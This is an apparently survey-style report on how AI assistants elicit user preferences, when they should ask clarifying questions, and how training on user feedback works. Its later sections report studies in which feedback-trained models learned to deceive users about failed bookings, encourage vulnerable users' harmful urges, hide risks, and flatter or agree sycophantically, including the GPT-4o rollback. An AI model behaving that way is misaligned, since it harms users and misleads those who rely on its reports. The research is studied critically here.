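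A reward model's scores may not show that its training data were bad. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on comparisons between chatbot answers after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of them. When half were swapped, the comparisons contained no information about quality. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was then no better than picking at random, but the highest score kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

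Computation is another obstacle, since training an agent can take millions of steps and the language model would have to score the behaviour throughout. Blair and colleagues suggest that the language model could instead write the reward function as ordinary code, which takes less computation to run but is less flexible. The 2024 paper also proposes alternating between training and conversation, so that users can comment on the mistakes the trained agent actually makes.

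*PRISM-X* (2026) reports a fuller test, for chatbots. Participants rated their conversations with four models, including one tuned to their own earlier preferences and one tuned to everybody's. In a similar test of IRDA, researchers could show Nina two agents, one trained on her reward model and one on Omar's, and ask her which is more respectful without telling her which is which.

### Whether the conversation creates the preference

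Nina might not have thought about garbage until the system mentioned it. If she then decides that a respectful agent picks it up, the system may have helped her discover what she thinks or told her what to think. In interviews, at least five of the study's 21 participants said that the system's guesses and suggestions had made them reconsider or clarify their definition of respect. Another kept their original definition.

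Blair and colleagues answer that people in unfamiliar situations usually have no finished preference to uncover. They cite psychological research on "preference construction", the idea that people work out many of their preferences only when they need them. On this view, a quick rating also constructs a preference, but with less thought, while reflection helps people build one from the values they already have. They also cite studies in which reflection made consumers' reports of their preferences more accurate, and the 2024 paper adds studies in which it improved doctors' diagnoses.

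The claim that people construct their preferences during the conversation is convincing for a game like this, since hardly anyone arrives with a view about respect among apple-picking agents. It also avoids the assistance game's assumption that the user's goal is fully formed before anyone asks. But if the conversation helps form the preference, whoever chooses the examples and suggestions influences the result. The comparison with doctors doesn't resolve this, because a diagnosis is right or wrong regardless of what the doctor thinks, and no such independent fact exists about Nina's idea of respect.

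The paper also argues that reflection helps people *communicate* their views even when it doesn't change them. People had firmer opinions about the self-driving car, and only one of the nine went back to revise their explanations, yet IRDA still beat the language-model baseline. The argument is plausible, but nine people and a p-value of 0.05 are thin support.

In both studies, participants gave the verdicts that served as the correct answers after the conversation, which makes the doubt hard to dismiss. If the system persuades Nina that garbage matters, her later verdicts will reflect this. Her IRDA model's prompt includes the garbage discussion, while the baseline's, at least in the 2024 description, includes only what she said before it. IRDA would therefore score higher whether the conversation had uncovered her view or created it. Nobody trains the language model on her answers, so it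 gets no reward for steering her, but it can still do so by accident.

Later experiments suggest this worry is realistic. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans give advice on other people's dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city. Most first discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. A control group read fixed AI-written considerations instead. Immediately afterwards, those who had chatted gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point questionnaire. By the next task, the difference had almost vanished.

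The conversations also took longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain part of the effect, and a questionnaire about general values differs from a definition of respect. But IRDA collected its verdicts at the point when the shift was largest, and it makes explicit suggestions, which those chatbots were instructed to avoid. A short-lived shift is also a problem for a lasting reward model, which could keep applying a view that its user held for fifteen minutes. The researchers recommend measuring people's values before such a conversation or some time later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had already questioned the assumption, common in this kind of research, that people's answers to moral questions are stable.

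Asking users to confirm the system's guesses about their preferences is not a reliable safeguard, because people can evidently approve of a description of themselves that is no better at predicting what they choose. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) showed people plain-language guesses about their preferences after each of 20 choices. One group could keep or remove each guess, and another could change its strength. In moral dilemmas, keeping or removing guesses improved predictions of people's other choices by 4.5 percentage points, and changing their strength improved them by 2.3 points. In choices between films, changing the strength added 2.6 points. Keeping or removing guesses added nothing measurable, though participants in that group still clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their taste.

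People's explanations don't always reveal why they chose something, either. Wu also asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and justify their choices. In a fifth of the trials, Wu secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. They had little at stake, and earlier studies found that people notice more often when the swap concerns their moral attitudes. Wu recommends having people state their criteria before they commit to a choice. IRDA instead asks for the verdict and the reason together, then suggests further criteria.

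A better study of IRDA would collect verdicts before the conversation, right after it and a few weeks later, and would give randomly chosen groups different suggestions. If one group heard about garbage and another about trespassing, and each kept caring about its own topic, the system would be creating lasting preferences. If both groups ended up with similar definitions, it would be closer to uncovering something they shared. The system wouldn't be the cause of every change, since one person's preferences also vary with the situation, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out. Nina may want strict boundaries during the harvest and a helpful neighbour after a storm. Because her reward model consists largely of a conversation in plain language, she can reread it and correct what she said, which she couldn't do with the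 weights of a neural network.

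## When an assistant should ask a clarifying question

IRDA asks about whatever its language model is least sure of. An assistant that carries out tasks needs a stricter test, usually the value of information, which is the expected gain in reward from learning an answer before acting. The assistant should ask only if this gain is larger than the reward lost by asking.

Current models mostly ask too little. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed instructions, many of them ambiguous, about where to place pieces, and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification in fewer than 9% of turns. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models vague requests from a simulated user, such as "I need something to keep him busy" from someone who wanted a particular toy excavator. After the conversation, each model had to pick the intended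 task from 15 candidates. On average, the models were right 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for office work and 32% for command-line tasks. GPT-5.4 typically ended the conversation after one or two turns.

Dai and colleagues also had 50 people play the assistant in an easier version with five products. The people found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model, but that gap is uncertain because the human score ranged from 18% to 67% depending on the product. A more telling result is that the models' median accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5% when they read the conversations that people had led. The models could evidently work out what the user wanted from good answers, but hadn't asked the questions that produce them.

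### The conversational assistance game

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapt the assistance game to chat. The hidden goal θ, which they call the user's intent, is now a description in ordinary language. As before, only the user knows it, and both players receive the same reward. The other parts change as follows:

- The state s combines the state of the outside world with the conversation so far.
- Both players can send messages. These include requests, questions, answers, attempts to do what the user asked, corrections, and a message that ends the conversation. The assistant may also act in the world, for example by editing a file.
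- The reward is R = G(s, θ) − C. The goal reward G measures how well the final state serves the intent and counts only once, at the end. C is the cost to the user of reading questions, writing answers and putting up with wrong actions, and the user can set it.

The user speaks first, and then the user and the assistant take turns. Most earlier work assumed that the conversation ends when the assistant acts. Here the designers can instead let the user end it, so the user can correct a bad result. Because the assistant can learn from the correction, it can get information by acting as well as by asking a question.

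To decide what to do, the assistant needs a model of how a user with a given intent would talk. Fixing this model leaves a partially observable problem for one agent, as in the original game. Nobody can solve this problem exactly because language can express too many intents and questions.

### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), looks one step ahead. It requires no training, and an ordinary language model does each part of the work:

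1. **Form a belief.** The model proposes several possible intents, five in the question-answering experiments, and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, stand in for Bayes' rule, b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π(m | s, θ). Here b is the old belief, b′ the new one, and π the probability that a user with intent θ would send message m.
2. **Value acting now.** The model drafts an action a and scores it against every intent. If the action is final, its value is V_act = Σ b(θ) · G(a, θ) − C(a). If the user can correct it, REVOIR adds the expected value of a second attempt, minus the cost of the correction.
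3. **Value asking.** The model drafts five questions. For each one, it imagines how a user with each intent would answer, updates the belief, and calculates what acting would then be worth. The value of a question is V_ask = E[V_act after the answer] − C(question) − C(answer).
4. **Compare.** If the best question has a higher value than acting, the assistant asks it. Otherwise it acts.

The value of information is E[V_act after the answer] minus V_act now. (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the name for the first term alone, which leads to the same decisions.) Leaving aside the burden of asking, this value can't be negative for an assistant that updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best of a fixed set of actions, since it could always ignore the answer. This argument assumes that a question changes only what the assistant knows, so it doesn't cover questions that change what the user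 wants, as some of IRDA's suggestions did.

### One question with two meanings

One of the test questions is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The answer is Edmund Gwenn for the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough for the 1994 remake. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the assistant estimates a 70% chance that the user means the original and a 30% chance that they mean the remake. Suppose also that the right name is worth 1 to the user, the wrong one is worth 0, and reading and answering a clarifying question subtracts 0.1.

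If the assistant's answer ends the conversation, naming Gwenn is worth 0.7 and asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The value of information is 0.3, three times the 0.1 penalty for asking, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can reply "No, the remake" at a penalty of 0.1, answering at once is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97. Answering is then better than asking, because a question would bother every user, while only 30% of them would need to correct the answer.

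| What happens after a wrong answer | Act at once | Ask first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the answer is final | 0.70 | 0.90 | Ask |
| The user corrects it at a cost of 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.90 | Act |
| The user corrects it at a cost of 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Ask |

The last row fits mistakes that are expensive to undo, such as a train ticket with a cancellation fee. Deleting the only copy of a photo belongs in the first row.

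The assistant can also name both actors. If we subtract 0.05 for the extra reading, this answer is worth 0.95, so it's better than asking. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to answer this way, and with more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that their scoring didn't penalize long answers. Even so, covering both interpretations seems sensible for a simple factual question. It works less well for actions, since an assistant can't both delete a photo and keep it.

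The example also shows why reducing uncertainty is the wrong aim. Suppose the user is equally likely to have seen the film on television or in a cinema. Finding out where they saw it would give the assistant one bit of information, whereas finding out which film they mean would give only 0.88 bits. An assistant that maximized information would therefore ask where they saw the film, even though the answer has no bearing on Santa.

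### How well REVOIR works

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on 380 cases of ambiguous questions. GPT-4o-mini played the user, and another copy of it scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The most detailed comparison used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the assistant. It scored 0.495 when it answered directly and 0.619 when it was given the right answer and only had to rephrase it, so clarification had limited room to improve the score.

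With its most generous settings, REVOIR scored 0.553 and asked 5.6 questions per conversation. A variant that maximized information asked 9.1 questions but scored only 0.536. ReAct, a much simpler method that uses a standard prompt to have the model alternate between reasoning and acting, scored only slightly lower than REVOIR, at 0.541, with 3.8 questions. Sampling 20 ReAct responses at every turn and choosing among them scored higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but used more than three times as much text.

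REVOIR stands out more clearly when users can make corrections. With the same settings, its questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation, and users made 1.3 corrections on average. This drop in questions is the adjustment needed in the Santa example. ReAct asked slightly more questions than before. However, the cost function in these tests did not penalise messages below a word limit, so ten short questions carried no penalty. That is an odd way to measure interruptions, and a user who set a penalty for each question would get different behaviour.

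The second test took place in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant had to prepare breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. In the table, "known" users are those whose preferences appeared in a method's training data or examples.

| Method | Known users | New users | Questions |
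|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
| Reflection-DPO, a model fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR with examples of users' preferences | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| A model that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences and asked roughly a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model, which satisfied about 44%. The result for new users is more informative, because the prompt for known users contained their preferences.

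Much of the gain comes from how REVOIR represents the user's possible preferences. The version in the table gives each one its own probability. Another version calculated the value of information the same way but considered complete user profiles instead. Without examples, it satisfied only 33–36%, no more than ReAct. Calculating the value of a question apparently helps little if the underlying estimates of the user's preferences are poor.

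Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also varied how much ReAct models reasoned before replying. Above the "low" setting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The extra reasoning seems to go into composing a better answer rather than checking what the user meant. The models tested were small and inexpensive, so the strongest current models may behave differently, but these results give no reason to expect that better reasoning alone will make an assistant ask when it should.

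Another weakness of REVOIR is that it looks only one step ahead. Suppose an assistant needs both a city and a date to book a train. Knowing only one doesn't let it book the right ticket, so each question has a value of zero and REVOIR asks neither. Training on whole conversations can in principle avoid this, because the reward arrives after all the answers.

### Training models to ask

An early method of this kind, by Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, rewards questions that make an ideal answer more likely. Someone asks for a pasta recipe, for example, and turns out to be vegetarian. GPT-4 sees a description of this person and writes the ideal recipe. A smaller model, which can't see the description, holds ten simulated conversations of up to three questions each. The training keeps the conversation s with the highest

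log p(g | t, s)

where t is the request, g is the ideal answer, and p is the probability that the original model gives to g. The smaller model then learns to ask the questions in that conversation, and the process repeats. After two rounds, its answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

A model trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer and might keep asking questions. Andukuri and colleagues prevented this by also training it on its own answers. Training it on GPT-4's ideal answers instead led it to make things up, presumably because those answers used facts about the person that hadn't come up in the conversation. In the kitchen test, STaR-GATE satisfied only 34% of preferences, about the same as an untrained model, so skill at asking questions doesn't necessarily carry over to a new kind of task.

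Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, train a model to consider how each reply affects the rest of the conversation. For every possible reply, a user simulator continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average, over these continuations, of

task success − min(λ · length, 1) + interactivity

Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, λ is its weight, and a language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. In one case, a simulated user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote one that dropped common words, without asking whether the user wanted that. CollabLLM first asked how the program should work. The finished program scored higher on immediate helpfulness, but the question scored higher on a measure that included the next two turns.

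CollabLLM raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 9.3% to 13.0%, while prompting the original model to ask questions raised it to 11.0%. In a study of 201 people writing blog posts, stories or personal statements, those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model and finished 10.4% sooner. These results are some of the best evidence that training with simulated users can help real ones, although a few participants complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

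The reward for interactivity is more doubtful, because the model gets it for asking a question whether or not the answer is useful. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) come closer to rewarding the value of information itself. They take a detailed description of a photograph, hide up to 15 of its details, and turn the rest into a short request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes its own description. Its reward is the share of hidden details it recovers. The gains from the individual questions add up to the total improvement over the original request, so rewarding the final result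 rewards all the questions together.

With one question per hidden detail, training raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without any questions, the trained and untrained models recovered similar amounts (13.6% and 14.8%), so the improvement came from better questions, not better guesses. In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to get the assistant to reproduce a picture they could see. With the trained model, they got closer matches in less time and with fewer questions. However, these participants could see exactly what they wanted, unlike users who start with a vague idea.

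| Method | What earns reward | What limits asking |
|---|---|---|
| Andukuri and colleagues | Making an ideal answer more likely | At most three questions |
| Wu and colleagues | Success and interactivity | A penalty for length |
| M R and colleagues | Recovering hidden details | A fixed number of questions |

Training a model to ask good questions doesn't teach it when to stop. When M R and colleagues let their trained models decide when to stop, the models asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), one run of a common reinforcement learning method produced a model that answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. A reward at the end of the conversation doesn't show which question helped, so *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a separate reward for the information gained at each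 turn.

Some methods do better at deciding whether to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in 85.6% of cases with vague instructions, and was right about whether to ask in 84% of all cases. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, while the burden on users increased.

### Many small questions about one large task

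A user who wants a whole website may leave hundreds of decisions unstated, and may not know that some of them exist. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, break such a task into a tree of small decisions. For example, a user types "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", and the system works towards a requirements document, the detailed specification programmers would build from. This method establishes what the user wants before the AI does the work, whereas debate checks an answer that already exists.

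The tree starts with five branches: an overview, core functions, general requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and the user's experience of the site. At each end point, the system asks the user to choose or rank a few options. The user can also say they don't care or don't know. The system summarizes the answers, revises the rest of the tree to fit them, and moves to the next end point. After the last end point, it writes the document.

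To test the method, Zhou and colleagues used language models to write requirements documents for 37 real websites, and had a simulated user answer questions based on one of these documents. The score is the share of the original document's requirements that the finished document met.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Free-form conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
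| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline 54% improvement is for Gemini and compares the tree with free-form conversation, which produced a worse document than asking no questions. Compared with no questions, the tree's improvement was 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and only about 4% for Claude. Free-form conversation also did worse than no questions for Claude, so an unstructured exchange can evidently leave an assistant further from what the user wants.

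Zhou and colleagues also tested the parts separately, and the results suggest that the tree matters more than the format of the questions. For the core functions, multiple-choice questions without the tree improved on free-form conversation by 4.7%. Adding the tree, even with a weaker model updating it, raised the improvement to 11.7%.

In the test with a real user, one person without software expertise worked through ten cases with GPT-5, following requirements the researchers supplied. The documents matched those requirements better as the conversations went on, and the person said the system gave them detailed control. The test shows little more than that a human can use the system, because it had no comparison method and the requirements were not the person's own.

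In one of these conversations, the person was asked three questions about a tool for monitoring website speed and answered "recommended" to two of them. Multiple-choice questions help users who don't know what to ask for, but they leave many of the decisions to whoever writes the options and marks one as recommended. Zhou and colleagues warn that the tree could amplify an early misunderstanding, since each answer shapes the questions that follow. They don't intend the method for safety-critical work.

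They also trained the model that asks the questions, using only the user's reactions. For a conversation with n replies, the reward is

−(number of "don't care" replies) / n

The average score on the test documents rose from 0.527 to 0.536, and to 0.559 when the reward also included an evaluation of the result. Zhou and colleagues see the rise to 0.536 as evidence that non-experts can improve a stronger model just by responding to it. That gain is tiny, and the reward has a weakness. Users may not care about things they should care about, such as backups, and a model can avoid "don't care" replies by never mentioning them. After this training, scores fell slightly for general requirements and business rules, though not when GPT-5 wrote the documents.

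### Simulated users and fixed intents

Nearly all these results depend on language models that play the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to check their simulated user. The people agreed with it about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In several of the disagreements, the people didn't notice that an answer that looked fine conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

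An assistant that acts first and counts on corrections needs users to notice its mistakes. In the Santa example with a correction cost of 0.1, suppose the user notices only half of the wrong answers. Acting at once is then worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.835, less than the 0.9 for asking. Acting first is better only if users catch more than about three quarters of the mistakes, and people are least likely to catch them on subjects they know little about.

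Dai and colleagues found that models identified the right product about as often with simulated users (42%) as with real ones (41%). But the real users were describing products that were already settled. Conversation should matter most for people who are unsure what they want, change their minds, contradict themselves, or hold something back for privacy, and Dai and colleagues say their simulator can't fully reproduce these people.

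The conversational assistance game shares this limitation because it fixes the user's intent before the first message. Like IRDA, an assistant built on the game can't tell whether a question has uncovered a preference or created one.

An assistant can also miss an important intent because it values a question only by the intents it has already thought of. Suppose the photo assistant's five hypotheses are all about which pictures count as old. No answer to "Do you have plans for any of these?" would change its decision, so it calculates the question's value as zero. When the album was one of the hypotheses, with the 10% probability used earlier, the same question was worth 4.4 before subtracting the penalty for asking.

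A question may give the assistant everything it needs for a task but reveal little about the user. The kitchen assistant needs to know that the user wants non-dairy milk, but not whether the reason is an allergy or concern for animals. The breakfast is the same either way, so asking for the reason has no value for this task. The reason would matter if the assistant later had to choose shoes for the user. If the reward included future tasks, the question would be worth asking, though the people who discussed John's exercise agent tended to react badly when an agent asked about their values.

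## Training on users' conversations, and the risk of influencing the user

After an assistant has learned when to ask questions, developers still need a reward to train the rest of what it says. They have taken this reward from paid raters, other AI models and users.

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow is an early example that relied on paid raters. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. The researchers gave Sparrow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. In one task, raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several ways to continue it. In another, they tried to get Sparrow to break a single rule, then reported whether it had. The researchers used the picks to train reward models for preference and the reports to train one that predicts rule violations,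 and they used both kinds of model in reinforcement learning. Because raters judged one rule at a time, developers could learn what was wrong with an answer, which they can't learn from a comparison alone.

Sparrow could also search the web and show raters the passage it relied on. When it answered factual questions with evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. When raters tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. The original model broke rules about three times as often, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). The 8% depends on how hard the raters tried and on a list of rules that Glaese and colleagues considered incomplete, so it doesn't estimate how often Sparrow would fail in ordinary use. The training could also amplify social biases that appear only across many answers, and a rule about a single answer can't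 catch those.

AI graders have since taken over much of the raters' work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that combines several graders, including one that penalizes padding and one that penalizes withholding an answer. Using a different grader for each fault works roughly like Sparrow's separate rules. The graders need regular recalibration because the weight people give to different qualities changes over time. Raters and graders are both substitutes for the user, and some developers now train on users' own reactions.

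### When the user's reaction is the reward

As in the conversational assistance game, the state includes the conversation so far, and the model acts by sending a reply y. The reward now comes from the user's reaction. It therefore depends not on a fixed goal θ but on the user's condition u when they react, meaning what they believe, feel and want at that moment, and the reply affects this condition:

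u_{t+1} ~ P(· | u_t, y_t), with reward r_t = R(u_{t+1}, y_t)

A reply can earn more reward by serving the user as they are, or by changing their state so that they give higher ratings. Training reinforces both because the rating is the same in either case.

Suppose the photo assistant can either free 15 GB and explain that it kept some holiday pictures, or delete everything and assure the user that they won't miss anything. 60% of users give the first reply a thumbs-up and 90% give one to the second, because nobody looks for the pictures until a month later. A common training method maximizes the average rating minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's average rating and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the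 original model gave the false assurance 1% of the time and β is 0.05, the trained model gives it about 80% of the time. With β at 0.5, the figure stays below 2%, but the model also learns much less from ratings that users gave for good reasons.

### Learning from what users say next

A user's next message usually carries more information than a thumbs-up. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again with feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, in 26.5% of the messages, while only 1.25% of the messages were praise.

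Jin and colleagues turn this feedback into training data by having the model rewrite its earlier answer based on the user's comment. The model then learns to prefer the rewrite to the original. It is also given a short description of the user's tastes, drawn from their past conversations. For requests the user didn't comment on, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model given the same description picks the best and the worst.

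They trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and had another model compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0% with rewrites and to 51.3% with the reward model. Ten people preferred the trained models' answers to the original Llama's about 73% of the time. A reward model that ignored who was asking already reached a 47.9% win rate, so knowing the individual user accounted for only a small part of the increase in win rate.

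Most of the benefit from users' comments depended on a filter that used an ordinary reward model to remove poor examples, including rewrites that scored lower than the original answer. Rewrites improved the win rate by 23.4 points with the filter and by 2.5 points without it. Any flaw in the reward model therefore carries over into the training data.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, manage without a reward model. They show the model the user's next message, o, and check how this changes the probability of each word of its earlier answer, y, to the conversation x:

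Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Once the model has seen the complaint, "yes" is still a likely first word, but continuing after it is not likely. If the probability of continuing falls from 0.6 to 0.03, A is about −3. When the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing.

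The gains on general tests were modest. After training on about 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen for their feedback, the model Qwen3-8B won 51.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of answer quality, up from 49.3%. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, it won 50.7% and got slightly worse at maths and coding. Adapting to a single user, played by a language model, worked much better. When this user liked short, casual answers, a smaller model beat its untrained version in more than 85% of comparisons after only 50 exchanges, and it soon adapted when the user's preferences reversed.

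A model that adapts this quickly to a preference for short answers could adapt as quickly to a preference for flattery. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish harmless signals from ones that push the model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour. The method also can't detect a successful deception. If a user believes the assistant's false assurance about the photos, thanks it and moves on, the method treats that reply as neutral or mildly positive feedback on the assurance.

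### Models that learned to manipulate their users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when users reward the wrong things. They let Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, talk to simulated users. They then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process with the new model.

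| Situation | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tells a therapy chatbot about an urge to use drugs or steal | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
| A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Hearing that the booking went through | Lie about the booking, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Someone is unsure whether to try something harmful | Having tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
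| Someone asks a political question | Agreement with their own view | Agree, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. At first all the users rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues cut the share who did to 2%. The model learned to identify those users from their character descriptions and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

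Simple arithmetic shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose these users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for sensible advice, and everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone sensible advice earns an average of 0.96, and encouraging only the 2% raises that to 1. The gain is tiny, but no lower ratings offset it, because the other 98% never see the harmful answers. Auditors are unlikely to see them either, since someone who reads 20 random conversations has about a two-in-three chance of missing these users.

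The obvious remedies did not work well. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely changed the therapy chatbot's behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's scores on tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some situations. In the booking task, however, the model trained this way stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked people out of travelling, which is harder to recognize as a fault.

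Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, partly for ethical reasons, and some of them are hard to believe in. The character descriptions for the 2% also included hints that the person was gullible, although other cues worked too. The experiments are good evidence of what this kind of training does when some users reward harm, but not of how many real users would reward it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

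Before the release, a small group of users had tried the update in a trial and liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. The trial measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly on users' ratings would probably do well on these measures, so the trial was a poor check on that part of the training. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have delayed the release.

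The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed the model's memory and other features, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, and the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with the failed booking, because the traveller finds out at the airport, but it doesn't help a user whose values the model has changed, since they may stay satisfied permanently. Kosoy's regret bound handles this case by using the values the user had before the change to evaluate it.

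### How far a conversation can move people

The damage from this kind of training depends partly on how easily an AI can change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 more points on a 100-point scale, and AI models moved them by about 13 more. In another experiment, which asked for real donations to Save the Children, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

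Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. This partly supports Kosoy's idea of limiting an AI to short answers, although the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion.

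Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much weaker effect in everyday use. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks, and randomly divided them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

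| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069.

The covert chatbot had a smaller effect partly because it had fewer chances to discuss basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to its home page, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned the subject. But if the whole effect fell on the other 60%, their opinions would have moved by only about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert chatbot could bring up basic income only in passing and at most once per session, while the open conversation was entirely about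 it. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards, when it was probably strongest. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and the difference was still 0.10 three weeks later.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't make people talk about politics. This is less reassuring about the systems in this report, because a user who asks for help with old photos is already talking about old photos, and IRDA's conversations are entirely about the value that the user has named. The open conversation is the closer comparison for these systems. Still, the persuaders in both studies were instructed to persuade, so the results indicate how much influence a model trained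 on users' reactions could have, but not how much of that influence it would learn to use through training.

### Users played by a model

Training on simulated users avoids experimenting on real ones. It also lets a model learn from the consequences of its own replies. Recorded conversations don't contain those consequences, because the user in them was answering somebody else. However, the simulator may not react as a person would, which adds a source of error.

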